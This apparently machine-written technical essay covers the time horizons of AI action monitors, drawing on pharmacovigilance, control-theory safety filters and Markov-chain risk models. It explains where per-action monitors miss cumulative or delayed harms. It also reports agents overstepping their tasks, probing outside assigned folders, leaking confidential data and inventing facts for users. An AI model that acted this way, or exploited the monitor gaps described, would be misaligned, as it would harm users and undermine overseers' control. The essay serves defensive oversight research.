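# How far ahead AI action monitors should look for delayed harms

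## What action monitors check and why late harms escape them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders. An action monitor is a second program or model that checks those actions and can pass, hold or block them, or alert a person. Most monitors assess an action by its immediate effects. This misses harms that build up over many steps that each look harmless, or that appear weeks after the agent has finished, so whoever sets up a monitor has to decide how far forward and how far back it should look. Medicine has worked on a similar problem since the 1960s, after a drug already on sale in dozens of countries turned out to injure unborn children. The methods developed in response are called pharmacovigilance, and some of them may work for AI agents too.

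### One step of an agent

An agent works in a loop. The underlying model proposes an action, usually a call to a tool, such as "delete this file" or "send this e-mail". The software carries it out, the agent receives the result, and the model proposes the next action. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of these actions and results.

A monitor that can block actions checks each one after the agent proposes it and before it runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formally describes a monitor that suspends the proposed call, computes the state it would lead to, and compares that state with a policy. If the policy allows the new state, the call runs. If it doesn't, the monitor discards the computed state and returns feedback to the agent, which can try something else. A monitor can also hold an action. In the design proposed in *A Five-Plane Reference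 Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent then waits until a person, or another agent with more authority, accepts or rejects the plan.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an action monitor in its "auto mode", where a classifier replaces the user's click on "approve". *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the classifier checks. File reads and searches skip the check because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because the user can review them later. Everything else (shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services) goes to a model that gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags in that first pass. When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. On 10,000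 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the full pipeline blocked 0.4% of harmless actions (its false positive rate). It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor slipped one dangerous command into the approval prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after fifty prompts, which is a good reason not to hold every action for a person to approve. But each planted command was plainly dangerous by itself, so the study doesn't show how well a monitor would catch harm spread over several actions.

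Some monitors check the records after an action has run. *SARC* (2026) places checks before, during and after each action. The check during execution can interrupt the action, for instance when costs mount. The check afterwards can compare the system's state before and after the action, but it can only prevent the next one, because a monitor has to hold an operation while deciding whether to block it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that a component that merely listens for events can't block the operation that produced them. *StepGuard* (2026) applies the same guard model either to a finished trajectory or to the history so far plus a candidate action. Before execution, the guard has to judge the action without seeing its result.

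### How every step can pass

Suppose an employee asks an agent to brief an outside contractor on a project. The agent opens a confidential file with the project's budget, which it has permission to read. It writes a one-page summary that includes the confidential figures and e-mails it to the contractor at the address the employee supplied. The agent has now sent confidential information outside the company, but a monitor that scores each action alone detects only a permitted read, some ordinary writing, and an e-mail that the user asked for.

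To catch this, the monitor needs enough information to connect the e-mail with the file read two steps earlier. In auto mode's original design, the read passes unchecked and the classifier never receives the file's contents. Anthropic strips them out because a hostile file could contain instructions meant to steer the classifier. The classifier could still flag the e-mail if the figures in it looked sensitive, but it would have no file to compare them with. By August 2026 Anthropic had added explicit rules about where confidential information may go, which should help in cases like this one, where the harm occurs when the e-mail is sent.

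*DreamGuard* (2026) distinguishes immediate risks, where an action is hazardous at the current step, from long-horizon risks, where an action looks benign at that step but contributes to a hazardous outcome through accumulation. Practice has mostly dealt with immediate risks. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), most guardrails in production as of May 2026 judged one call at a time. *SafePred* (2026) found that existing benchmarks also focus on immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms, so a high score on them doesn't show how well a monitor handles those harms.

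In a delayed version of the e-mail example, the contractor does nothing with the figures for four months, then uses them to overcharge the company on the next contract. Latency is the time between an action and the moment its harm can be observed. Here it is four months, during which the company has no loss to record.

### Three time settings

The look-ahead horizon is how far into the future, in steps or in time, a monitor tries to predict before it lets an action run. A monitor with a horizon of zero covers only the action's direct effect. To stop the leak when the agent opens the file, a monitor would need a horizon of at least two steps and would have to predict an e-mail that the agent hasn't proposed yet.

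The look-back window is how much past activity a monitor uses to judge the present action. With a window of two steps, the monitor would see the confidential file when the agent proposes the e-mail, without needing to predict anything. *RATION* (2026) gives a working example of a longer window. Its monitor keeps running totals of the agent's actions and checks each proposed call against both rules for single calls and limits on the totals. It blocks a call that breaks an explicit rule. If a call would push a total past a softer, behavioural threshold, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value to avoid interrupting again at the same level. Raising the threshold is sensible for usability, but the increases compound, and after five interventions the threshold is about 7.6 times its starting value.

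The follow-up window is how long after an action someone tracks its outcomes. The company in the example would need a window of at least four months. Much current monitoring doesn't track outcomes for anywhere near that long. In healthcare, *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) finds that oversight of language models concentrates on acute harms, above all suicide and self-harm content, while slower psychological harms can't be reduced to any single response or conversation. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that harms such as emotional dependency or the loss of a skill accumulate over months of use, so fixed tests of a model's output before release can't detect them even in principle.

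None of these settings can replace another. A long look-back window does little about a harm that begins with the present action. A long follow-up window can't prevent the first case of a harm, though it may prevent later ones. Williams and Scurrell find that drug safety is the closest analogue among industries that already do long follow-up.

### Pharmacovigilance and thalidomide

Pharmacovigilance is the science of detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of medicines, vaccines and medical devices. Much of the work happens after a product reaches the market. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected reactions, and analysts check whether a drug and a reaction appear in the same reports more often than expected by chance.

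Its modern form dates from thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in the late 1950s. Doctors in some fifty countries came to prescribe it for morning sickness, though the company had not tested it on pregnant women. Cases of phocomelia, a rare malformation of the limbs, had appeared in Germany by 1959. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* suggesting a link. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that he had noticed malformations, normally found in about 1.5% of babies, in up to 20% of those whose mothers had taken the drug. Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion in Germany. Estimates of the toll differ; *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* puts it at about 12,000 infants, of whom 40% died. The United States avoided this toll because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had withheld approval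 for lack of safety data.

McBride could see the effect because it was a thirteenfold rise in something visible at birth. A rise from 1.5% to 2% would probably have escaped any single doctor. Governments responded by setting up systematic reporting of suspected reactions, and in 1968 the World Health Organization created an international programme to pool the reports. The programme started with 10 member countries and had 165 by 2019, according to *WHODrug*.

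Trials before approval still aren't enough on their own to detect late harms. Companies design them mainly to show that a drug works, in small, selected groups of patients. For medicines taken over long periods, the European recommendation is at least 1,000 participants in total, with 300 followed for six months and 100 for a year. Many drugs for rare diseases fall well short of that. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* found that, of 101 such drugs for chronic use approved in the European Union between 2011 and 2023, one met the six-month recommendation and seven met the twelve-month one.

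Some harms surface late. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* looked at medicines that were taken off the market. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first published report of a reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal. Because the study covered only withdrawn drugs, these figures measure how slowly serious harms came to light but not how common they are. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed a less selected group, 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the US regulator between 2011 and 2020. The regulator later took safety action on 36 of them, most often a new warning, at a median of 2.2 years after approval.

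### What a clean test allows

Trials miss harms for two separate reasons, rarity and lateness, and only rarity yields to a bigger trial.

A study can miss a rare harm because it has too few cases. If each case has a probability $p$ of harm, the probability that $n$ independent cases all show no harm is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when $p \approx 3/n$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. So when a study of $n$ cases finds no harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. For example, if a study finds no harm in 3,000 cases, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000.

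How reassuring it is to find no cases of a harm in a trial depends on how common the harm is without the drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, or 3,000 person-years, without a case of liver failure. The trial rules out rates above 1 per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 a year, the drug could multiply the risk almost a hundredfold and the trial could still find no cases.

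The same arithmetic applies to an agent. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test tasks before release and finds no harm. If customers then run 200,000 tasks a day, the clean test is compatible with up to 200 harmful ones a day. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of a benchmark of 520 prompts, where the rule of three gives an upper limit of nearly 0.6%. For rarer harms, a clean result on that benchmark provides very little evidence. It is 0.77 times as likely for a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts as for one that does harm once in 2,000, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all.

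Even these limits are probably too generous for agents, because they assume independent trials. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, had 200 agents work through the same 18 tasks and recorded when an agent "probed", or went beyond its assignment, for example by searching outside its task folder. Probing occurred in 18% of tasks. If it had been independent across tasks at that rate, about 194 of the 200 agents would have probed at least once, but only 72 did, in nearly nine tasks each on average. When behaviour clusters within agents like this, 3,600 test tasks provide much less information than 3,600 independent trials.

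A trial can also miss harms because they appear after it ends. Let $F(T)$ be the share of eventual harms that become visible during a trial of length $T$. The trial observes harm at the rate $p \cdot F(T)$, so the rule of three limits that product, and the upper limit on $p$ becomes $3/(n \cdot F(T))$. If a tenth of the harms appear in time, 3,000 cases with no observed harm are consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000. If none do, $F(T)$ is zero and the trial puts no upper limit on $p$. The expected number of observed harms is then zero for every $n$, so a drug that eventually injures everyone who takes it gives the same trial result as a harmless one.

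Counting in person-years can hide whether a study followed patients long enough to detect late harms. Six thousand patients followed for six months and 300 patients followed for ten years both add up to 3,000 person-years, and the rule of three gives both studies the same upper limit on the rate of harm. Only the second could reveal a harm that takes two years to appear. Likewise, if an agent leaves behind an account with overly broad permissions and an intruder finds it three months later, a million one-hour test runs will not include the intrusion.

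### Where drugs and agents differ

Drug regulators and the people who oversee agents are in much the same position at release. They have only a short test on a limited sample to go on, wide use is about to begin, and some of the harm will take time to show. Both also need to know how many people or agents were exposed because, as Jiang and Colditz stress, incident reports alone don't give rates. But drugs and agents differ in ways that affect which methods carry over. Agents change much faster. In March 2026 Anthropic ran its auto mode classifier on Sonnet 4.6, and by that summer outside testers were attacking auto mode with Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 as the agents, so a harm that takes a year to appear may well surface after the version that caused it has gone. An agent's "dose" also has no agreed unit. Jiang and Colditz propose measuring it by how often a behaviour occurs across completed tasks,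 counting tasks instead of hours because models work at different speeds. The last difference favours agents, because an operator can stop every copy at once, whereas a patient can't undo a dose already taken. But stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done, and Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts sent messages, financial transactions and deleted data among the actions that nobody can undo.

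## Finding the last point at which a harm can be stopped

The point of no return is the last moment at which someone can still prevent or undo a harm already under way. For a message, that is the moment before it is sent, while deleted data often stays recoverable until its last backup expires. Anyone choosing a monitor's time horizons should start by listing the harms the agent could cause and estimating this point for each, because it limits how long a check can wait.

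### Four time patterns

Some harms are immediate. An agent e-mails a patient's test results to the wrong person, and the damage is done when the e-mail leaves.

Other harms occur only when a later event triggers them. If an agent turns off the nightly backup to save disk space, nobody loses data until a disk fails.

A cumulative harm comes from the combined effect of several actions. For example, a purchasing agent might sign a yearly software subscription whenever a team asks for one. Each contract is within the agent's spending limit, but together they exceed the company's budget.

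A harm can also be spread thinly over many people. For example, a customer-service agent might wrongly refuse one in fifty refund requests, each worth about €8. Few customers will fight over €8, and a single refusal looks like an ordinary mistake.

For each harm, the list should record its latency, its point of no return, what makes it grow, and who could notice it:

| Harm | Latency | Point of no return | What makes it grow | Who could notice it |
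|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results sent to the wrong person | None | The moment the e-mail leaves | The recipient forwarding it | The recipient |
| Backup switched off | Until a disk fails | The disk failure | New data without a copy | An administrator who checks the backup job |
| Too many subscriptions | Months, until the bills exceed the budget | The cancellation deadline of each contract | Every further order | The finance department |
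| Wrongly refused refunds | Weeks or months, until the cases form a pattern | When the company can no longer identify the customers and repay them | Every further customer | An analyst who compares refusal rates |

The point of no return can come before or after the harm becomes visible. The company can still repay its customers after it discovers the wrong refusals, so it can look for the harm itself. With the backup, it's too late once the harm appears, so the administrator has to look for the cause (a backup job that no longer runs) while everything still seems fine.

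Many entries in such a list will be guesses. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers a starting point for estimating the point of no return. It presents a registry of 536 tools that agents use, sorted by how well someone can undo their effects. The five classes are no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. A registry entry can also state an undo window, which ends at the tool's point of no return. The draft labels class 333 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. Unknown tools count as irreversible, which seems the right default for any harm whose point of no return nobody has worked out. The draft labels may still be too optimistic, since 67 of the 148 that Sufi reviewed with AI assistance moved to a more severe class, while 75 stayed the same.

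### When an action can wait for the next check

The following rule is our own derivation, not a published standard. It uses three durations, all in the same unit. $P$ is the time from the action to the point of no return. $C$ is the time from the action to the next check that can detect the problem. $R$ is the time needed to respond, including completing the repair.

If the monitor lets the action run, that next check is the first remaining chance to catch the problem, and the repair finishes at $C + R$. So the action may pass now if

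$$C + R < P.$$

If the inequality fails, the monitor is the last safeguard. Before the action runs, the monitor has to block it, hold it for a person to review, or make it easier to undo.

The monitor must therefore look ahead as far as the point of no return, but it doesn't need to look as far as the harm. It never needs to look further ahead than $C + R$, because a later check can deal with any point of no return beyond that.

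Suppose an agent deletes some access logs while tidying a server, and investigators looking into a break-in will need them eight months later. The company keeps backups for 30 days, a weekly audit checks for missing logs, and restoring them takes two days. In the worst case, the agent deletes the logs just after an audit, so the company notices after $C = 7$ days and restores them $R = 2$ days later. The total of $C + R = 9$ days is well under 30, so the monitor can allow the deletion.

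Suppose the company keeps backups for only five days. Waiting for an audit and then repairing the logs can take nine, so the monitor has to hold the deletion unless the next audit is less than three days away. Faster repairs wouldn't solve this, since the audit alone can come two days too late. Daily audits would ($1 + 2 = 3$), and so would keeping backups for ten days. The monitor doesn't have to predict the break-in in either version. It only has to recognise that the last copy will disappear before anyone checks, provided that someone has already put missing logs on the list of harms.

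The rule sets a minimum, because a check can miss a harm even when it is capable of detecting it. With 30-day backups, the audits on days 7, 14 and 21 all leave enough time for a repair. If each audit has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing the deletion, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. With ten-day backups, only the first audit leaves enough time, so the company has a one-in-ten chance of losing the logs. Partnership on AI recommends weighing an action's stakes together with its reversibility, and adding checks before the point of no return is one way to do that.

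An agent can also move a point of no return without touching the thing at risk. Suppose the monitor allows the deletion when backups are kept for 30 days. Three days later, the agent cuts backup retention to 5 days to save storage. The logs now disappear on day 5, two days before the audit. On its own, the retention change looks routine. A monitor that relies on later checks therefore has to treat changes to backups, audits and alerts as risky in themselves, and recalculate $P$ for everything that still depends on them.

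Maintenance engineers use a similar calculation. The P-F interval is their term for the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the failure itself. A worn bearing may vibrate for weeks before it seizes. According to Reliabilityweb, a publisher for maintenance professionals, inspections make sense only if they happen more often than once per interval and leave enough time to act. The method also requires the interval to be reasonably consistent. Operators of agents rarely have enough past failures to know whether their interval is consistent, so they should plan with the shortest plausible value of $P$ rather than the average.

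Car makers already do this. Their safety standard, ISO 26262, defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time. The end of the interval is hard to determine, though. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that engineers record the time of a fault precisely but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazard begins.

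With the disabled backup, $P$ is random, so the rule can limit the risk but can't remove it. If 2% of disks fail in a year, the chance that a disk fails during nine days without a backup is about 0.05%. That may well be acceptable for holiday photos but not for hospital records.

### Why a finite plan can be enough

The log example relies on a person who checks later. Control engineering, which deals with steering machines such as robots and aircraft, has a more rigorous version of the idea, and that version is the best argument for short horizons.

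*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) starts by observing that a system can satisfy every limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. A car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time. To stay safe, a system must remain in states from which some course of action keeps it within the limits forever. Engineers can compute all of these states in advance, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system.

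A predictive safety filter avoids most of that computation. Before each action it searches for a plan of $T$ steps that begins with the proposed action, respects the limits throughout, and ends in a small "terminal set", where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If such a plan exists, the action runs unchanged. If not, the filter alters the action as little as possible. It solves

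$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\;\; g(x_i, u_i) \le 0,\;\; x_T \in S_f,$$

where $x_i$ is the predicted state after $i$ steps, $u_i$ the action at that step, $f$ the model of the system, $g \le 0$ the limits, and $S_f$ the terminal set.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) explains how a plan of $T$ steps can guarantee safety for all time. The filter always keeps the previous plan in reserve. After the first step of a valid plan, the remaining steps still lead to the terminal set. If the filter can't find a new plan, it follows the old one to its end, and the terminal controller takes over. The guarantee holds only if the terminal set is safe and the model predicts the plan's outcome correctly. When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits,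 and the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

For a coding agent, the terminal set could be all states in which its changes exist only in a separate copy of the project. The agent can stop in any of these states for a year without harming anyone. A monitor then only has to look far enough ahead to confirm that the agent can return to one of them, no matter how late the harm from a faulty release would appear.

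Stopping the agent isn't enough by itself. Once the logs are deleted, the backups keep expiring whether or not the agent is running, so the state "stopped, with 30 days of backups" isn't terminal until someone restores the logs.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, applied safety filters to agents built on language models. They define a failure margin $\ell(s)$, the distance between a state and failure, and a value

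$$V = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t),$$

which is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it follows the best possible policy $\pi$ from now on. When $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable, so the point of no return is where $V$ falls below zero. (SafetyDrift, a method for forecasting violations by agents, uses the same phrase in a looser, statistical sense.)

One test of a trained filter was a shopping task with a $50 budget. The cart starts out too expensive, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Failure becomes certain once the agent has too few moves left to bring the total down to $50, even by removing the most expensive items. This can happen several moves before checkout. An untrained Llama model removed the wrong items and ran out of moves. The trained filter kept 7 of 8 carts within budget, compared with 5 of 8 for the model it was built on. GPT-4o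 also kept 7 within budget without special training, so the task is more useful as an example of failure becoming certain before checkout than as evidence that the filter helps.

Pandya and colleagues found stronger evidence in a simulated driving task. They trained a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 82% of runs when it was always in control. They then let it take over only after an alarm from a monitor trained to predict whether the very next action would cause a crash. Success barely improved over having no recovery policy, because by the time the alarm sounded the car often couldn't avoid the crash. Their own filter, which learned from longer-term outcomes, intervened early enough to help. But it overestimated its fallback policy's ability to recover. It classified only 56% of the actions from which that policy failed to recover as unsafe, and placed the point of no return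 too late for the other 44%.

### What the next check can't see

$C$ is the time until the next check that can detect the problem, which may be much longer than the time until the next check of any kind. For example, an audit that lists the existing logs without comparing them with a record of what should exist will never reveal that a log was deleted.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measured this effect with a robot arm. The robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, the filter succeeded in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed in 85% of trials. A simple classifier judged 87% of the ordinary test images correctly, but most of those images were safe. When safe and unsafe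 images counted equally, its accuracy was 63%. Validating a monitor on mostly harmless actions can likewise overstate how well it detects harmful ones.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera showed a spill once it happened, but it couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. More frequent checks wouldn't have helped, because the first visible sign was the spill itself. For harms like this, $C$ effectively exceeds $P$, and the monitor needs either another source of information or a more cautious threshold.

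A monitor with poor information has to refuse more safe actions to catch the same share of hazards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared filters for a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. When all the filters were set to miss the same share of hazards, the one whose internal representation tracked the block refused about half as many safe actions as the others.

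*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the gap between where a language-model agent's failure starts and where it shows. The benchmark has 596 agent trajectories, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent and the user asks for nothing harmful. In the risky ones, the agent makes a mistake that later steps build on. In one, after a lookup of a hotel's address fails, the agent invents an address and assures the user that the hotel is directly on the beach. Most of the trajectories are synthetic. A model inserted one to three errors into a safe trajectory, and Wang and colleagues kept the result only if three people agreed.

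Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, of 80 out of 100 at telling safe from unsafe trajectories when it read them to the end. Wang and colleagues then cut each unsafe trajectory right after its first risky action, leaving only what a monitor would see if it had to decide at that point. Sonnet's score fell to 64, and no other model did noticeably better. Most models tended to label the shortened trajectories safe. Some of the drop may come from the different mix of trajectories, since three quarters of the full ones were unsafe but only half of the shortened ones were. Newer models would probably score higher on both tests. Still, a monitor that can wait sees the consequences of a mistake as well as the mistake itself, and it can use the rule to decide when it can safely wait.

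The models did much worse at finding where a failure began. A model scored only if it named the type of mistake and placed it within three steps of its true position. The best model scored 38 out of 100, while trained people scored 73. This affects $R$, because whoever repairs the damage has to know which step to undo.

### When undoing is only partial

People can often recover only some of what was lost, but the rule treats recovery as all or nothing. In the log example, the nightly backup doesn't contain entries written since it last ran, so their loss can only be stopped before the deletion runs. A monitor can do this easily by requiring a fresh copy first.

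Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for restoring something exactly: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider must have seen the changed state or acted on it. Most backup plans cover only the first condition. A backup can't undo a document leak because the third condition has already failed.

Restoring even a complete backup can do damage if people have kept working. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the original file from a snapshot removed both edits in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes paragraph by paragraph removed only the agent's edit, but when the two edits touched the same line, the merge tool left the conflict for a person to resolve. Deleting a database table that an agent had created likewise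 erased a row that someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. Undoing an action can therefore become harder or more damaging well before the backup expires. For shared files, $P$ should be the time until a clean restoration becomes too difficult, which may be hours even when the backup lasts a month.

Like *POLAR* (2026), other recent work treats reversibility as a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which software can only partly roll back. Few systems can undo outside changes even in part. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest capability and that undoing external effects such as payments was rarer still.

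*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can repair the damage itself, using a benchmark of 50 tasks. Each task begins on a virtual computer where an agent has already caused harm, for instance by exposing personal data or running malicious code, and gives the agent 15 or 50 steps to repair the damage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered poorly without help, and its fixes were slow and sometimes unsafe. Li and colleagues then had it choose among ten recovery plans, using a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of such plans. Human raters preferred the resulting recoveries to the unaided ones an estimated 67% of the time.

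That is a real improvement, but it measures which recovery people preferred, not how much of the damage was undone. In one task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. A good recovery means deleting the message, checking who still has access and sharing the file in the right place, but anyone who opened the spreadsheet in the meantime still knows what it said.

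Li and colleagues also found that people generally favoured fast, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones, though the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. This means $R$ in the rule depends on what counts as repaired. Removing a malicious program may take minutes, but replacing every password it could have read may take days. The benchmark also begins after someone has detected the harm, so its step limits cover only part of $R$ and none of $C$.

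### Harms without a decisive step

A cumulative harm can go through even when every step satisfies the rule. Suppose the company can cancel each software subscription within 14 days, and the finance department reviews new contracts weekly and needs two days to cancel one. Then $C + R = 9 < 14$, so every order may pass. But if the problem is the total, a reviewer who looks at contracts one by one will miss it, because each contract seems reasonable, and the deadlines will go by.

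Control engineers would solve this by making the total part of the state. If the monitor tracks the money committed so far, it can identify the order that would take the company over its budget and stop it. Budgets for irreversible actions work the same way.

The refused refunds are a harder case because no single refusal takes the company past a limit, and a careful human employee would also get some of them wrong. The harm lies in the rate of wrong refusals, which nobody can estimate from one case. If the acceptable rate is one in 100 valid claims but the agent's actual rate is one in 50, a reviewer who samples 50 valid claims would expect to find one wrong refusal instead of half of one. For this kind of harm, $C$ depends on how quickly cases accumulate, and a longer look-ahead horizon doesn't shorten it.

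## Calculating the chance of harm within a set number of steps

The rule $C + R < P$ sets how far ahead a monitor must look, but the monitor also needs to know how likely harm is within that distance. It can estimate this by treating the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states and whose next state depends only on the current one. The calculation takes little enough computation to repeat before every action. However, its accuracy is limited by the choice of states, and in one prominent test a much cruder rule would probably have scored just as well.

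### From past trajectories to a probability

To build a chain, an engineer divides the situations an agent can be in into a few states, such as "has read nothing sensitive" and "has read customer data". One further state means that a violation has occurred. The engineer then goes through past trajectories and counts the moves between states. If the agent was in state $i$ a total of $n_i$ times and went to state $j$ on $n_{ij}$ of those occasions, the estimated transition probability is

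$$P_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}.$$

These probabilities form a matrix $P$ with one row for each current state. The row for "violated" has a 1 in its own column and zeros elsewhere, so the chain can never leave that state. The agent may behave perfectly after leaking a file, but the file is still leaked. This also makes the arithmetic easy, because the chance of being in the violated state after $h$ steps is the same as the chance of having violated at any point until then:

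$$\Pr(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps} \mid \text{state } i) = (P^h)_{i,\,\text{violated}},$$

where $P^h$ is the product of $h$ copies of $P$.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) sorts agents into five risk levels called safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. In its data, no agent went straight from safe to violated, so a monitor that looked only one step ahead from a safe state would have put the chance of a violation at zero. From safe, 32% of moves led to mild and 14% to elevated. A violation followed 13% of the time from mild and 7% of the time from elevated. The chance of a violation within two steps of a safe state is therefore $0.32 \times 0.13 + 0.14 \times 0.07$, or about 5%. Within five steps, it is about 27%.

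### Why a threshold needs a horizon

The simplest chain has two states, "fine" and "violated", and the agent moves from the first to the second with probability $p$ at each step. It gets through $h$ steps without a violation with probability $(1-p)^h$, so the risk is

$$1 - (1-p)^h.$$

With $p = 0.002$, the chance of harm is about 1% over 5 steps and 63% over 500, though the agent behaves the same way in both cases. An instruction to block anything with a risk above 5% is therefore incomplete without a horizon. This agent would pass with a horizon of 25 steps and fail with 26.

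The formula assumes that $p$ stays constant. The philosopher Toby Ord made the same assumption about agents failing at tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but used human working time instead of steps. He withdrew the assumption in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that the risk of failure seemed to fall as a task went on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such data can't be used to determine whether the risk falls within each task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant.

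The same thing can happen with violations. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 0.004 per step. The average is still 0.002, and the risk over 5 steps is still 1%. Over 500 steps, however, the risk is 43% instead of 63%, because half the tasks never lead to a violation. The average risk among the runs still free of violations would fall over time, although no task had become safer. Operators should therefore estimate the risk separately for each type of task.

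Zhao also found, in four experiments on a synthetic task, that two open models got fewer of the same first steps right when the task had twice as many steps, largely because the prompt also contained longer lists. The experiments measured accuracy, not safety, but they are a reason to be careful about applying a $p$ measured on short test runs to an agent that will work for much longer.

### SafetyDrift

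Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent's state by three properties. Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, from none to passwords and other credentials. Tool power is the strongest capability it has used, from reading files to accessing the network. Neither can go down during a run. The third property is whether the agent's actions can be undone. The three properties give $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ combinations, which twelve rules sort into the five risk levels. For example, reading credentials is "elevated", while sensitive data plus network access plus an irreversible action is "violated".

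They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, most of them about nine times, and obtained 357 trajectories with an average of 8.3 steps. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps by the tool used and the sensitivity of the file. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. The results differed enormously by type of task:

| Task type | Runs | Runs with a violation | Estimated risk within five steps |
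|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any state |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Under 5% from any state |

Pooling the task types gives misleading numbers. In the pooled chain, the risk within five steps is 46% from a mild state but only 29% from a critical one. This happens because agents in mild states were mostly doing communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in all four task types. Within each type, the risk rises with severity.

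The SafetyDrift monitor therefore uses a separate chain for each type. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor updates the state, looks up the precomputed risk, and intervenes if that risk exceeds a threshold. On 72 test runs, it flagged 94.7% of the violating runs, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and 11.8% of the safe ones. Claude Haiku, judging each step separately, flagged 52.6% of the violating runs and 38.2% of the safe ones. Showing Haiku the three most recent actions raised these rates to 57.9% and 47.1%.

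The test had only 38 violating and 34 safe runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's false positive rate runs from 5% to 27%. A bigger problem is that the type of task predicts most violations. Of the 186 violating runs in the whole dataset, 180 were communication or data-handling tasks, compared with 20 of the 171 safe runs. A test set with the same proportions would have 36 of its 38 violating runs and 4 of its 34 safe runs in these two types. A rule that flagged every such task at the start would then detect $36/38 = 94.7\%$ of violations with a false positive rate of $4/34 = 11.8\%$, exactly matching the monitor's scores. The type of task probably accounts for all of the monitor's success in deciding which runs to flag, and the chain contributes at most the timing.

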